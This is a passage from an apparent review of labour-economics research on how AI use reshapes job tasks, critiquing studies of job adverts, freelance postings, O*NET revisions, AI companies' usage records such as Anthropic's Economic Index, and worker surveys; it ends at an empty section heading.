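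Comparing similar workers solves this problem only if their duties are similar, and people with the same job title may have different duties. The evidence that crossover spreads among colleagues has the same weakness, and the effect is small. When someone in a workplace was already using AI for a crossover task, 3.1% of their colleagues used it for that task the next month, compared with 2.5% in workplaces where nobody was. Workers may have copied each other, or their employer may have had more of that kind of work.

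Among workers who used AI for a task for the first time, the share who did so again the next month was 54.1% for communicating with customers, 44.2% for advertising copy, 15.0% for explaining financial information and 9.9% for legal research. 凤凰网 suggests that people are more cautious where mistakes could be serious. That may be true, but people also need to do some tasks more often than others. Someone who does legal research twice a year and always uses AI for it has only about a one-in-six chance of doing any in a given month. Customer communication comes up constantly in many jobs, and is one of the crossover tasks that workers are most likely to have done all along.

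The wording of the prompts is also ambiguous. Prompts for crossover tasks were on average 20 characters shorter than prompts for workers' own tasks, supplied background more often, and asked for explanations or instructions less often. OpenAI's researchers conclude that people were borrowing expertise from AI instead of learning the task themselves. But people who had done the task for years would not need an explanation either. Crossover prompts also asked for checks slightly more often, which fits the researchers' account better, because people have more reason to want a check on work they don't know well.

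OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) concludes that jobs could broaden while their titles stay the same if these activities become regular responsibilities. It may be easier to find out whether the responsibilities are new by looking at the requests specialists receive. If salespeople have taken over analysis that they used to request from analysts, the analysts should receive fewer requests once the salespeople start using AI. If the requests continue as before, the salespeople either already did this analysis or are doing work that nobody used to do, and only a record of their work from before they had AI could show which.

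## What job adverts, freelance projects and official task lists show

Job adverts, freelance postings and O*NET's descriptions of occupations go back further than records of AI use, so researchers can compare them from before and after people started using AI. But the way people describe work can change even when the work doesn't.

### Scoring nine million adverts

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used adverts from Lightcast, a company that collects them from more than 220,000 websites. They drew a sample of about 9.4 million from over 188 million American adverts posted between January 2021 and June 2025. Whereas the newspaper study counted words, they had language models list and rate the tasks in each advert:

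1. One model extracts between three and ten tasks and matches each to a skill mentioned in the advert. Tasks that need a specialised skill get a weight of 2, and tasks that need only a general one get a weight of 1.
2. A second model labels each task. A task is directly exposed if an ordinary AI tool could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. It is indirectly exposed if that would require extra software built around the tool. Otherwise it is unexposed.
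3. The advert's exposure is the weighted share of directly exposed tasks plus half the weighted share of indirectly exposed ones.

One advert for a senior technical consultant lists seven specialised tasks and one general one, so the weights add up to 15. The directly exposed tasks have a combined weight of 11 and the indirectly exposed ones 4. The advert's exposure is therefore 11/15 + ½ × 4/15, or 0.87.

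The same model applies the same instructions to every advert, so average exposure changes only if employers post different adverts, not just because AI has improved since 2021. But the weights don't represent hours, so a specialised task counts the same whether it takes one hour a week or thirty.

Average exposure was 0.58 for senior adverts, 0.43 for junior ones and 0.38 for intermediate ones. The intermediate group contains 87% of the sample, because it includes every advert without clear wording about seniority.

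### Hiring shifts and rewritten adverts

Wang and colleagues grouped the adverts into cells by occupation, industry and seniority, and compared each quarter with 2021. They split the change in average exposure into three parts, one more than in the within and between formula:

- Hiring shifts: change in each cell's share of adverts × its exposure in 2021
- Redesign: each cell's share in 2021 × change in its exposure
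- Interaction: change in share × change in exposure

In the earlier example of clerks and advisers, hiring shifts would account for −8 points, redesign for −15 and the interaction for +2, which add up to the same 21-point fall.

The table shows how much each part contributed from the third quarter of 2023 to mid-2025.

| Adverts | Hiring shifts | Redesign | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 39% | 9% |
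| Junior | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| Intermediate | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Senior | 71% | 24% | 5% |

These are shares of all movement, whether it raised or lowered exposure, so they aren't quite shares of the overall fall.

Wang and colleagues conclude that senior jobs adjusted mainly through hiring, and junior jobs through a broader mix. Yet redesign accounts for a smaller share in junior adverts than in the other two groups. The junior mix is broader only because of the interaction, which came mostly from cells where junior hiring grew as exposure fell, or shrank as exposure rose. In the most exposed third of occupations, exposure fell most in junior adverts, but the table contains no evidence that employers rewrote junior jobs more than others.

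The total change is also small. Average exposure fell by 0.015, from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 after. If redesign accounted for about 40% of that fall, it lowered exposure by 0.006. In an advert with ten equally weighted tasks, replacing one directly exposed task with an unexposed one lowers the score by 0.1. The redesign would therefore have the same effect as making that replacement in about 6% of adverts.

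Some of the change began too early for ChatGPT, released in late 2022, to have caused it. Average exposure peaked in early 2022, and senior hiring began moving away from exposed work in the second quarter of that year. Rising interest rates are another possible cause, because much exposed work is in industries sensitive to them, such as finance. To allow for this, the researchers repeated the calculation within each industry sector. The hiring shifts were smaller but still lowered exposure, and the estimate for redesign hardly changed. Movement between sectors therefore can't be the whole explanation, but interest rates may also affect which occupations a bank hires.

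Redesign began to lower exposure around the third quarter of 2023, which fits the spread of AI better. But the formula can show redesign even if no employer has changed a job. Suppose two banks post equal numbers of adverts for analysts, with exposure of 0.7 at one and 0.5 at the other. If the first bank stops hiring, the average for the cell falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the formula counts the whole fall as redesign. Comparing adverts from the same employer for the same job would avoid this problem, though it wouldn't show whether existing employees' work had changed.

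### What clients combine in a freelance project

Freelance postings describe single projects rather than whole jobs. In their report for OpenAI and Upwork, Chin and colleagues used a list of more than 400 standard tasks, which Upwork compiled from over 3,000 more detailed activities. A project's bundle is the set of different tasks in its posting. A language model marked a posting as AI-related if the client asked for AI skills, required AI tools or wanted someone to improve AI's output.

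AI-related projects contained 3.35 tasks on average and other projects 3.19, a difference of only 5%. The combinations of tasks differed more. A pair of tasks counted as uncommon if it had appeared in fewer than 200 postings before generative AI. On average, uncommon pairs made up 8.4% of the pairs in an AI-related project and 2.4% in other projects.

In nearly all the uncommon pairs, each task had appeared in at least 200 earlier postings, so clients were mostly combining existing tasks. But two fairly rare tasks will seldom appear together by chance. In a million earlier postings, two unrelated tasks that each appeared 10,000 times would have appeared together in only about 100.

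More than half of the uncommon pairs combined an AI task, such as generating video, with a traditional one, such as editing it. When both tasks were traditional, only 2.2% or 3.4% of pairs were uncommon, depending on the definition of an AI task. These shares are close to the 2.4% for projects unrelated to AI, although the two calculations weight projects differently. Clients therefore seem to have added AI work to familiar projects more than they rearranged the traditional tasks. Chin and colleagues caution against concluding that AI has broadly led clients to recombine traditional tasks.

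AI-related work spread across more activities. Building chatbots and machine-learning models fell from 21.8% of the tasks in AI-related postings in 2023 to 17.8% in 2025. AI-generated writing also lost share, while video production, social media campaigns and marketing automation gained share.

The researchers did not track which pairs of tasks clients stopped buying together. The closest evidence that clients separated tasks is that some work left the marketplace. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, postings for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of all postings. Content writing made up 14.5% of a sample of ChatGPT conversations but 1.3% of recent Upwork postings. A client who used to commission an illustrated article may now write the text with AI and hire a freelancer only for the illustrations.

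But this pattern has many exceptions. Chin and colleagues compared each category's share of ChatGPT use with its share of Upwork postings in early 2023. In 43 of 63 categories, the Upwork share later fell if the ChatGPT share was higher and rose if it was lower. In the other 20, it moved the opposite way.

### Larger projects at similar hourly rates

AI-related projects had much larger budgets than other projects of the same type posted in the same month.

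| Measure | Difference for AI-related projects |
|---|---|
| Budget for fixed-price projects | +52% |
| Hourly rate in the posting | +1.5% |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days of hourly contracts | +41% |

The last two rows imply that a client would spend about 43% more on an AI-related hourly contract (1.015 × 1.41 = 1.43), almost entirely because of the extra hours. The difference for fixed-price projects is similar, so the larger budgets probably reflect larger projects more than higher hourly pay.

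AI-related projects contained only 5% more tasks, so most of the extra hours must have come from individual tasks taking longer. Chin and colleagues suggest that AI may encourage clients to try more versions and spend more time refining the result. Clients who want a chatbot may also be asking for a bigger project than clients who want a web page repaired, even if Upwork puts both in the same category. To find out whether AI makes projects grow, researchers would need to compare similar projects from the same client before and after the client started using AI.

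### Why projects change faster than jobs

Chin and colleagues think freelance markets may reveal changes early. A client can post a new kind of work, buy one part of a larger role, or ask for tasks that different specialists used to do.

Suppose a company wants its designer to edit videos too. If the designer is a freelancer, the company can add editing to the next posting, and people who can do both will apply. If the designer is an employee, the company may have to provide training, agree on a new salary and find other work for its video editor. It may also need to change what it rewards, as the Latin American bank did before its account managers moved into business lending. If the new arrangement saves only a little, as Gans expects from small changes in job boundaries, the company can easily put it off.

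But a broader project doesn't necessarily mean a broader job. A freelancer's closest equivalent to an employee's job is all the projects they work on in a week. If a client combines a design project and a video project that the same freelancer used to do separately, the posting becomes broader but the freelancer's week stays the same. To find out whether freelancers' work has changed, researchers would have to add up the tasks and hours across all the projects each freelancer does.

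### Putting a price on a task

Employers pay for a whole job, so a payslip doesn't show what any one task is worth. Official American statistics don't either, because they report wages and employment by occupation. The payroll company ADP and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab have started a project to estimate the quantities and prices of individual tasks. *Unbundling jobs* (Richardson and Wang, 2026) reports its first results.

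The study started with more than 5 million job adverts from ADP's clients and the payroll records of over 9 million workers. From these it selected about 7,000 workers in certain IT jobs at more than 600 employers from 2019 to 2025. It identified 25 of O*NET's intermediate activities in the adverts, then estimated how pay varied with each activity after allowing for age, gender, year and company.

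Jobs that included designing databases or advising others on technology paid more, while those that included monitoring or maintaining computer systems paid less. Five activities were worth less in 2023–2025 than in 2019–2022, including diagnosing system problems, documenting technical designs and explaining technical details. Richardson and Wang report only the direction of these changes.

Estimating task prices from wages requires strong assumptions. Suppose two people of the same age and gender work at the same company. Both monitor systems, and one also designs databases. If the first earns $40 an hour and the second $46, the method attributes the extra $6 to database design. That is correct only if the second person would also earn $40 without that task. The second person may instead earn more because they are better qualified, and the researchers did not control for education.

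The method also assumes that each task adds a fixed amount to pay, whatever else the job involves. In Gans's model, pay depends on the job's most expert task, so removing monitoring from the database designer's job would leave the hourly wage unchanged. If he is right, the same task can add different amounts to pay in different jobs.

Adverts also usually leave out how many hours each task takes. An advert can show that a job includes database design, but the data would stay the same if that work grew from 5 hours a week to 20. If researchers use the advert through which each person was hired, they will miss any tasks the person has gained or lost since then.

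A task's estimated price may fall because AI has made the task cheaper, or because employers have given it to less experienced staff, who earn less for other reasons. Richardson and Wang describe their findings as an early proof of concept.

### When O*NET changes but the work doesn't

O*NET surveys each occupation only about every five years, according to Wang and colleagues, and keeps the old task profile in between, so comparing an old release with a new one can miss changes in occupations that haven't been resurveyed. Covering 912 occupations in five years would mean surveying about 180 a year, but the number in each release varies. Release 30.1 updated 78 occupations with data from workers and experts, according to O*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance*, and O*NET updated 208 in this way in August 2026.

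This schedule can make a sudden change look gradual. If AI changed every occupation on the same day, and O*NET surveyed a fifth of them each year, the database would show only 20% of the change after one year and all of it after five. A reworded survey question would spread through the database at the same rate, so on a graph it could look just like a new technology spreading across occupations.

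O*NET's rating scales include examples that show people what a given score means. O*NET has updated many of these examples in its questionnaires on knowledge and work activities, to modernise and clarify them (*Supporting Statement Part A*, 2021). If a harder example now illustrates a score of 4, someone who used to answer 4 may answer 3 even though their work hasn't changed.

An occupation's scores can also change because O*NET redraws the boundaries between occupations. According to the same document, O*NET updated its list of occupations to match the official 2018 classification. If such an update merges two occupations, the new scores describe a different group of jobs, so comparing them with either earlier occupation's scores could show a change that no worker experienced.

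The sources of O*NET's information have also changed. *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills* describes how occupational analysts filled the original database and surveys of workers and experts then updated it. Part of any difference between an early release and a later one may therefore be a difference between what analysts and workers think a job requires. According to recent O*NET reports, analysts still rate abilities and skills, while a combination of AI and experts now rates work styles. O*NET has also used ChatGPT to help identify new tasks involving drones, according to its *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. If AI helps write the descriptions, researchers who use them to study AI's effects may partly be measuring how a language model describes work.

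Researchers can avoid some of these problems. O*NET's *Appendix 5. Historical Summary of Database Content Changes* sorts changes by whether they came from data collection, new kinds of information, or other edits. A careful comparison would use only the changes from data collection, and only for occupations that O*NET had surveyed twice with the same questions. More revisions may be coming. NCDA's *U.S. DOL seeks input to inform modernization efforts for CareerOneStop and O*NET* (2026) reports that the US Department of Labor asked for public advice on modernising O*NET in July 2026.

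### AI and changing skill requirements

In *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026) used O*NET to study how requirements changed within occupations between 2011 and 2025. They looked at abilities, skills and knowledge, such as deductive reasoning or chemistry, rather than tasks. For each occupation, they multiplied each requirement's level by its importance and calculated how much the product had changed.

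The researchers measured AI exposure in two ways. The first uses AI models' scores on 383 benchmarks, or standard tests, from 2023 to 2025. The researchers matched each test to the requirements whose descriptions most resembled it. Deductive reasoning was the most exposed requirement on this measure. The second measure counts research papers and news items about AI that relate to each requirement.

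Within occupations, the more exposed requirements rose slightly more. An extra 0.25 on the benchmark measure of exposure, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with an extra rise of about 0.5 percentage points. But when the researchers added up all the requirements in each occupation, the total fell more in more exposed occupations. An extra 0.25 of exposure was associated with a fall of about 3.5 points using the benchmark measure and 6.5 using the publication measure. Cantarella and colleagues conclude that AI is making jobs more specialised, with higher requirements in a few areas and less breadth overall.

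The first result is compatible with the fall in exposure within jobs that Wang and colleagues found in adverts. A paralegal who stops drafting and starts checking AI's drafts has lost an exposed task, but may need to read more carefully than before.

The second result doesn't measure breadth directly. If an occupation's three requirements all fell from 60 to 50, the total would fall from 180 to 150, but the occupation would be no more specialised. The measure can't distinguish this from an occupation that kept one requirement at 60 and needed less of the other two.

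The first result depends partly on weighting by importance. When the measure of change leaves importance out, the association with benchmark exposure falls from 0.020 to 0.008 and is only weakly significant, and the association with the publication measure disappears. Because the researchers weighted both exposure and the change in requirements by importance, errors in the importance ratings could make the two appear related. They think this is unlikely, because importance multiplies a level of exposure but a change in requirements, and that change can be positive or negative. They also compared requirements within the same occupation, which removes differences in average importance between occupations but not errors in the rating of a single requirement.

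The publication measure also, oddly, ranks stamina as the most exposed requirement. The researchers think this reflects interest in robots and physical automation, but their search terms for stamina included "sustained performance", a phrase that a paper on AI could easily use about software.

To limit the effect of revisions in O*NET, Cantarella and colleagues excluded occupations last updated before 2013 and averaged the scores from all the releases in each year. Comparing requirements within the same occupation also removes the effect of any revision that raised or lowered all of that occupation's scores equally, but not the effect of rewording the scale for a single requirement, which can change that requirement's score in hundreds of occupations. The association with benchmark exposure is about three times as strong for knowledge as for abilities, and knowledge is one of the areas where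 O*NET changed its scales. That may be a coincidence, but researchers should check whether the scale changes contributed to the difference.

The survey dates are a bigger problem. With a five-year cycle, some scores in a 2025 release would come from surveys in 2020 or 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Even an occupation surveyed in 2025 could have changed at any time since 2011, and generative AI was widely used for only the last few of those years. The researchers could test generative AI's role by repeating the analysis on only the occupations that O*NET last surveyed before late 2022. If exposed requirements had risen just as much in those occupations, generative AI could not be the reason.

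## What records of AI use can and cannot show

O*NET goes years between surveys of an occupation, whereas an AI company can count yesterday's requests to its models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have all sorted such requests by occupational task. Most of the results are usage shares, the fraction of recorded AI use that concerns each task. A usage share resembles a task share, but it can rise while workers spend less time on the task.

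### From conversations to occupational statistics

The companies start with a sample. For *Economic primitives*, the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) took a million conversations from individual accounts and a million exchanges from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. All of them came from one week in November 2025. Claude matched each one to an O*NET task. Anthropic then added up the matches and left out small groups to protect privacy. For example, a combination of country and task needed at least 15 conversations and five accounts to appear.

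Each step limits what the figures can show. Anthropic samples conversations, not people, so someone who has 50 a week counts 50 times as much as someone who has one. The classifier gives each conversation a single task, even if it begins with a client's contract and ends with an invoice. Once Anthropic has added up the matches, nobody outside the company can tell whether the people who used Claude for drafting in November still did so in February. OpenAI's second crossover study avoided this last problem by following the same workers.

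### Six editions of the Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic has published the Index since early 2025, and has changed both its contents and its methods along the way.

| Edition | What it added | What complicates comparison with earlier editions |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Share of conversations for each O*NET task; automation versus augmentation | – |
| March 2025 | A second set of figures | – |
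| September 2025 | Use through the API; use per person by country and US state | The API figures start here |
| January 2026 | Estimates of each task's complexity, skill level, purpose, autonomy and success | A newer Claude model did the classifying |
| March 2026 | Choice of model; differences between new and long-standing users | Coding moved from chat to the API |
| June 2026 | Hourly patterns; types of output; a survey linked to usage | Continuous sampling replaced one-week samples; chat figures now include Cowork, an agent for office work |

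Some of these changes are large enough to affect the main results. Anthropic classifies a conversation as automation if the user hands Claude a task, and as augmentation if they work on it together, for example by revising a draft. Automation rose from 41% of chat conversations in January 2025 to 49% in August, then fell to 45% in November. The share in which users gave an instruction and took the result fell by 7 points between August and November. People may have taken some of their work back from AI, but Anthropic had also changed which Claude model it used to classify conversations and had given Claude new features such as file creation and memory. Anthropic says changing the classifier usually has modest effects. Classifying the same conversations with both models would show how much of the 7-point fall came from the change of model.

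The March 2026 edition, *Learning curves*, has a similar problem. Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of chat conversations in November to 19% in February, partly because programmers were moving from chat to Claude Code, which uses the API. Claude Code splits work into many small requests, and the classifier labels each one separately. A bug fix that used to be one conversation might become 30 records spread over several tasks, even if the programmer's work stayed the same.

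The timing of the sample also affected the results. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of chat conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday during the sample week. The June edition should be less affected by timing because Anthropic now samples conversations every day. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A one-week sample taken then would have made tax work look like a major use of AI.

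### Why the companies' figures are not comparable

OpenAI's equivalent is called Signals. *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), which OpenAI published in October, sorts work requests into 165 of O*NET's intermediate activities and covers nearly 100 countries. According to Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, the data run from the first quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. When the activities are grouped more broadly, the largest American use in early 2026 was making decisions and solving problems (21.6% of work requests), followed by thinking creatively (15.6%) and writing up or recording information (11.8%). On average across 74 countries, the top ten activities made up 56.0% of requests at the start of the data period and 51.1% at the end.

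The number of categories alone could produce a large gap between that 51.1% and Anthropic's 19%, even if people don't use Claude for a much wider range of work. If people spread their requests evenly, the top ten of 165 activities would account for 6% of them, while the top ten of the roughly 3,000 tasks in Anthropic's data would account for only 0.3%. The companies also count different things.

| Source | What counts as one use | Whose use |
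|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Signals | One message | People with individual accounts, for work |
| Anthropic, chat | One conversation | People with individual accounts, for any purpose |
| Anthropic, API | One prompt and its response | Mostly businesses |
| Microsoft Copilot study | One conversation, which may count towards several activities | Copilot users |

The unit of counting makes a big difference for tasks that take many exchanges. In Anthropic's June data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds. OpenAI would count that chat as 13 uses and Anthropic would count it as one. Both companies would count a translation that took a single message as one use.

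Google's study (Iscenko and colleagues, 2026) also matches Gemini conversations to O*NET tasks. Bick and colleagues could not include it in their comparison because Google has not published the figures for individual tasks.

They converted the other three companies' data to the same 332 intermediate activities, which removes the problem of unequal categories. The shares still differed a great deal, with correlations ranging from 0.08 between Anthropic and Microsoft to 0.38 between OpenAI and Anthropic. The rankings of the activities were much more alike, with rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.69. The companies' records are therefore a fair guide to which activities people use AI for most, but a poor guide to how much more they use it for one activity than for another.

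### When the usage share doubles and the hours fall

Even a perfect record of AI use would not show how people spend their week. Suppose a group of paralegals drafts 100 documents a month. At first they use AI for 50 and send it 4 messages per document. A year later they use it for all 100 and send 8 messages per document, because they now ask it to write whole documents instead of single paragraphs.

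| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Messages about drafting | 200 | 800 |
| All messages | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Drafting's usage share | 20% | 40% |
| Hours each paralegal spends drafting per week | 10 | 4 |
| Drafting's share of a 40-hour week | 25% | 10% |

Drafting's share of AI use doubles while its share of working time falls by more than half, both because AI does more of the drafting. If the paralegals had instead started drafting far more documents, both shares might have risen, and the AI company's records could have been identical.

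Bick and colleagues express the number of messages as a product of three things:

Messages about a task = amount of the task that workers do × share of it for which they use AI × messages needed each time

In the example, the second and third factors both double, which gives four times as many messages. The formula doesn't include the time a person spends on the task.

A task's share of AI use can fall even as people use AI more for that task. Writing fell from 34% of ChatGPT requests in July 2024 to 21% by late 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). If total requests grew by more than 62% over that period, the number of writing requests also rose, and their share fell only because other requests grew faster.

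### What else the records miss

The 10 hours and the 4 hours in the example would have to come from timesheets, because an AI company only has records of work done with its product. Those records leave out the contract a paralegal drafts by hand and the colleague who never uses AI. Anthropic also acknowledges that although Claude's records include conversations that match the task of giving a lecture, it is unclear whether these reduce the time teachers spend lecturing.

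New tasks are hard to detect because the classifier works from O*NET's existing list. If someone spends the morning checking the work of five AI agents, which isn't on the list, the classifier has to use the nearest match, perhaps "modify software to correct errors". This also affects one of the Index's best-known figures, the share of jobs with at least a quarter of their tasks in Claude's records. That share rose from 36% in early 2025 to 49% by January 2026, and barely moved in March. Anthropic adds each edition's tasks to those it has already seen, so the figure can't fall when people stop using AI for a task. It can also level off while people keep finding new uses, if those uses aren't on O*NET's list.

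Anthropic's second method, which doesn't need the list, groups similar requests and describes each group. Anthropic used it to find that requests for automated trading and for finding sales leads had at least doubled their share of API traffic between November and February. These groups can show a new kind of request, but not whether the task is new to the person making it. In the January edition, Anthropic reported a group only if it had at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts, and a task that has just appeared in a few workplaces is unlikely to reach that size.

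Usage shares can also change when different kinds of people start using AI. Suppose 1,000 programmers use a chatbot, and 60% of their messages are about code. Then 1,000 shop managers join and send just as many messages, 10% of them about code. Coding falls from 60% of all messages to 35%, although no one has changed what they do. Anthropic saw something like this among its users in early 2026, when a rise in sign-ups brought in more casual users. The newest users devoted 44% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had joined a year earlier.

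People who stay may also move to another product. The category that includes programming fell from 11.7% to 6.7% of American work requests to ChatGPT in the year to early 2026, but Rijo notes that Signals leaves out Codex and company accounts. Some programmers have probably taken their work to Codex or a competing agent. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that within OpenAI it had largely replaced ChatGPT for business. By June, Codex produced 64% of the text that business customers got from the two products, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*.

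When people switch from chat to an agent, they may send fewer messages even as they leave more of the work to AI. The median chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

Most usage records don't include the user's occupation, so researchers infer it from the task, which can be misleading. In Anthropic's June edition, managers made up 23% of survey respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers evidently use Claude for a lot of other work, such as writing or analysing data, which the classifier attributes to writers and analysts. OpenAI's first crossover study avoids this mistake by using the occupations people stated when they signed up.

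### Would jobs lose their skilled tasks?

The January edition also estimated whether jobs would become more or less skilled if people stopped doing the tasks they use Claude for. O*NET doesn't give an education level for each task, so Anthropic trained a statistical model on the education typical of each occupation and used it to predict, from a task's wording, how many years of schooling the task requires. For example, legal secretaries usually have 12 years of schooling, but the model predicts 17.7 years for their task of searching for relevant laws and court decisions, because that task resembles the work of lawyers and paralegals.

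Tasks across the economy required an average of 13.2 years of education, compared with 14.4 for tasks in Claude's records, so removing Claude's tasks left less-skilled work in most occupations. Technical writers, for example, would lose the task of reviewing published material and recommending revisions (16.4 years) but keep drawing sketches (13.6). In a few jobs, the remaining work was more skilled. Property managers would lose routine record-keeping but keep negotiations and meetings with boards.

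The calculation assumes that a task leaves the job when people use AI for it. But in the same edition, Anthropic classified 52% of chat conversations as augmentation, in which the person still works on the task. If the task stays, the result can change completely. The table below uses four of the travel agent's tasks, with invented hours and Anthropic's estimates of schooling. The last two columns assume that AI makes the agent three times as fast at the first two tasks but can't do them alone.

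| Task | Years of schooling | Hours before | AI's tasks disappear | Elasticity close to 0 | Elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and selling tours | 13.5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Working out costs | 13.4 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Requesting tickets | 12.0 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Collecting payment | 11.5 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Average, weighted by hours | | 12.6 | 11.8 | 12.2 | 13.0 |

If the first two tasks disappear, the average schooling the job requires falls by almost a year. If the agent keeps them and can't sell many more tours, the drop is about half as large. If faster planning lets the agent sell many more, the job becomes more skilled. Claude's records could look the same in all three cases, so they can't show which jobs are becoming less skilled.

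Anthropic's estimate of AI's effect on productivity depends on the same unknown, the elasticity between the tasks in a job. If the elasticity is 1, AI would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over ten years. The figure falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 if the elasticity is 0.5, and rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 if it is 1.5.

Anthropic points out two other limitations. Schooling measures expertise poorly in some work, such as an electrician's wiring. Claude also tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it, so skilled workers may become more valuable for judging its output. In that case, a technical writer would still need to know how to review a publication, even if AI wrote the first set of recommendations.

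### Observed exposure

Earlier exposure scores estimate what AI could do. In a separate study of the labour market, Anthropic proposed a measure called observed exposure, which also considers what people already use it for. A task counts only if it meets two conditions. Eloundou and colleagues must have rated it in 2023 as a task that a language model could make at least twice as fast, with or without extra software. Claude's records must also contain enough work-related use of it. The measure then gives full weight to tasks that AI does automatically and half weight to tasks that people do with AI's help:

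Observed exposure = the sum, over all tasks that count, of share of working time × weight

The hypothetical paralegal originally spent 40% of the week on drafting, 30% on research, 20% on clients and 10% on filing. Suppose firms have automated drafting, people do research with Claude's help, and nobody uses Claude for filing, although it could do that work. Observed exposure counts automated work in full and assisted work at half, so the paralegal's is 40% + ½ × 30%, or 55%. A measure of what AI could do would count research in full and include filing, for a total of 80%.

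Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure there was only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers were at 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had zero observed exposure.

These scores don't measure what people in the occupation do with AI. In Bick and colleagues' survey, 81% of programmers used generative AI at work, but only 30% of customer service representatives and 27% of data entry keyers did. The scores and the survey could both be right. If a company sends its invoices to Claude through the API, data entry becomes more exposed even if no data entry keyer uses AI. The company may employ fewer keyers, and those who remain may type as before. In that case, observed exposure reflects a threat to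 the number of jobs rather than a change in their tasks.

Anthropic used the measure to look for effects on employment and found no clear increase in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting a job in an exposed occupation was about 14% lower than in 2022, though this was barely statistically significant. Such comparisons can't show whether people who kept their jobs did different work. Observed exposure can't either, because it relies on one estimate of how long each task takes, so the paralegal's score would still be 55% if drafting time fell by half.

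### Asking workers about each task

Bick and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, and weighted the answers to match official statistics. The survey showed respondents ten activities for their occupation, of which they regularly did 4.7 on average. Because the survey also records tasks that people do without AI, the researchers could calculate the share of workers doing a task who use AI for it, which chat records can't provide.

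| Activity | Workers doing it who use generative AI for it |
|---|---|
| Reading documents to gather technical information | 61% |
| Preparing research reports | 61% |
| Analysing data for trends or relationships | 58% |
| Developing marketing plans or strategies | 55% |
| Driving vehicles to or at work sites | 0% |
| Recording service or repair activities | 0% |

The zeros are less certain than they look, because the researchers included activities with as few as 20 respondents. If a tenth of all workers used AI for an activity, a sample of 20 would still contain no users about one time in eight.

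They describe the use of AI as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers use AI, and the same is true for two out of five tasks. But only about 3% of tasks have a usage rate above 50%, and none has a rate above 70%. Even when a task suits AI well, many of the people who do it still work without AI.

AI use varies more between workers than between tasks. The task explains about 11% of the variation in whether someone uses AI for it. The task and the individual worker together explain 44%, while age, sex, race and education add very little. This may be partly because people who learn to use AI for one task go on to use it for others. Among current users, those who had already used AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users. An average for paralegals could therefore combine some whose jobs AI has changed a great deal with others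 whose jobs it has hardly changed.

The survey's task shares correlate only weakly with those from the chat records, at 0.34 for Anthropic, 0.11 for OpenAI and 0.10 for Microsoft. Bick and colleagues blame much of this mismatch on the classifiers. More than 15% of ChatGPT messages fall under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. If an economics professor asks AI to analyse data for a paper, the request would fit under researching topics in the professor's field in O*NET's description of the job. A classifier without information about the user's occupation will probably assign the request to a general activity about analysing data.

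These catch-all activities make AI use look more concentrated than it is. The ten largest activities account for 46% to 61% of use in the chat records, but only 22% in the survey. A few of them also cause most of the disagreement between the survey and the companies' data, and a single activity accounts for at least half of the squared difference for each company.

Better classification wouldn't remove all the disagreement. The survey counts a task once for each worker who regularly uses AI for it, while a chat record counts every message or conversation, so tasks that need a lot of discussion make up a larger share of the chat data. The Anthropic data in the comparison also came out earlier, in March 2025, five months before the first round of the survey, and people may have changed how they used Claude in between.

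The survey has some of the same gaps as the usage records. Respondents see tasks from O*NET's list, so the survey can't identify new ones. They report whether they use AI for a task, but not how long the task takes. They may also overlook AI built into other software, such as automatic writing suggestions, which is why Bick and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound.

### What usage records do better

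Usage records show changes much sooner than any survey of workers. Anthropic could see a surge in requests about tax before the deadline and a drop the day after. If a new model suddenly made AI good at a task, the change would probably appear in usage records within days but might take years to appear in O*NET.

The records are also large enough to cover uncommon work. A task that makes up one in 10,000 conversations would appear about 100 times in a sample of a million, while a survey of 5,000 people might include only one or two who do it. The companies can also compare dozens of countries at once with the same method, which would be very expensive with interviews.

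The greatest advantage of usage records for studying jobs is that they show how a person and AI divide a task. In a survey, a writer who discusses every paragraph with Claude and one who asks for a finished article would both say they use AI for writing. Their conversations show the difference and don't depend on anyone's memory. Usage records may therefore be the best available evidence of reshaping, such as a shift from writing to checking. They are much weaker evidence that a worker has dropped a task, because a task can also disappear from the records when the worker does it without AI or moves to a different AI product.

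Users could supply some of the missing information. For its June edition, Anthropic linked the survey answers of about 9,700 users to samples of their recent sessions, so it knew each person's occupation as well as what they used Claude for. These users were not typical workers, since about 30% had computer or mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of all American employees. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most of their tasks within a year, but Anthropic did not ask how many hours they still spent on each task.

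## What a study over time would have to record

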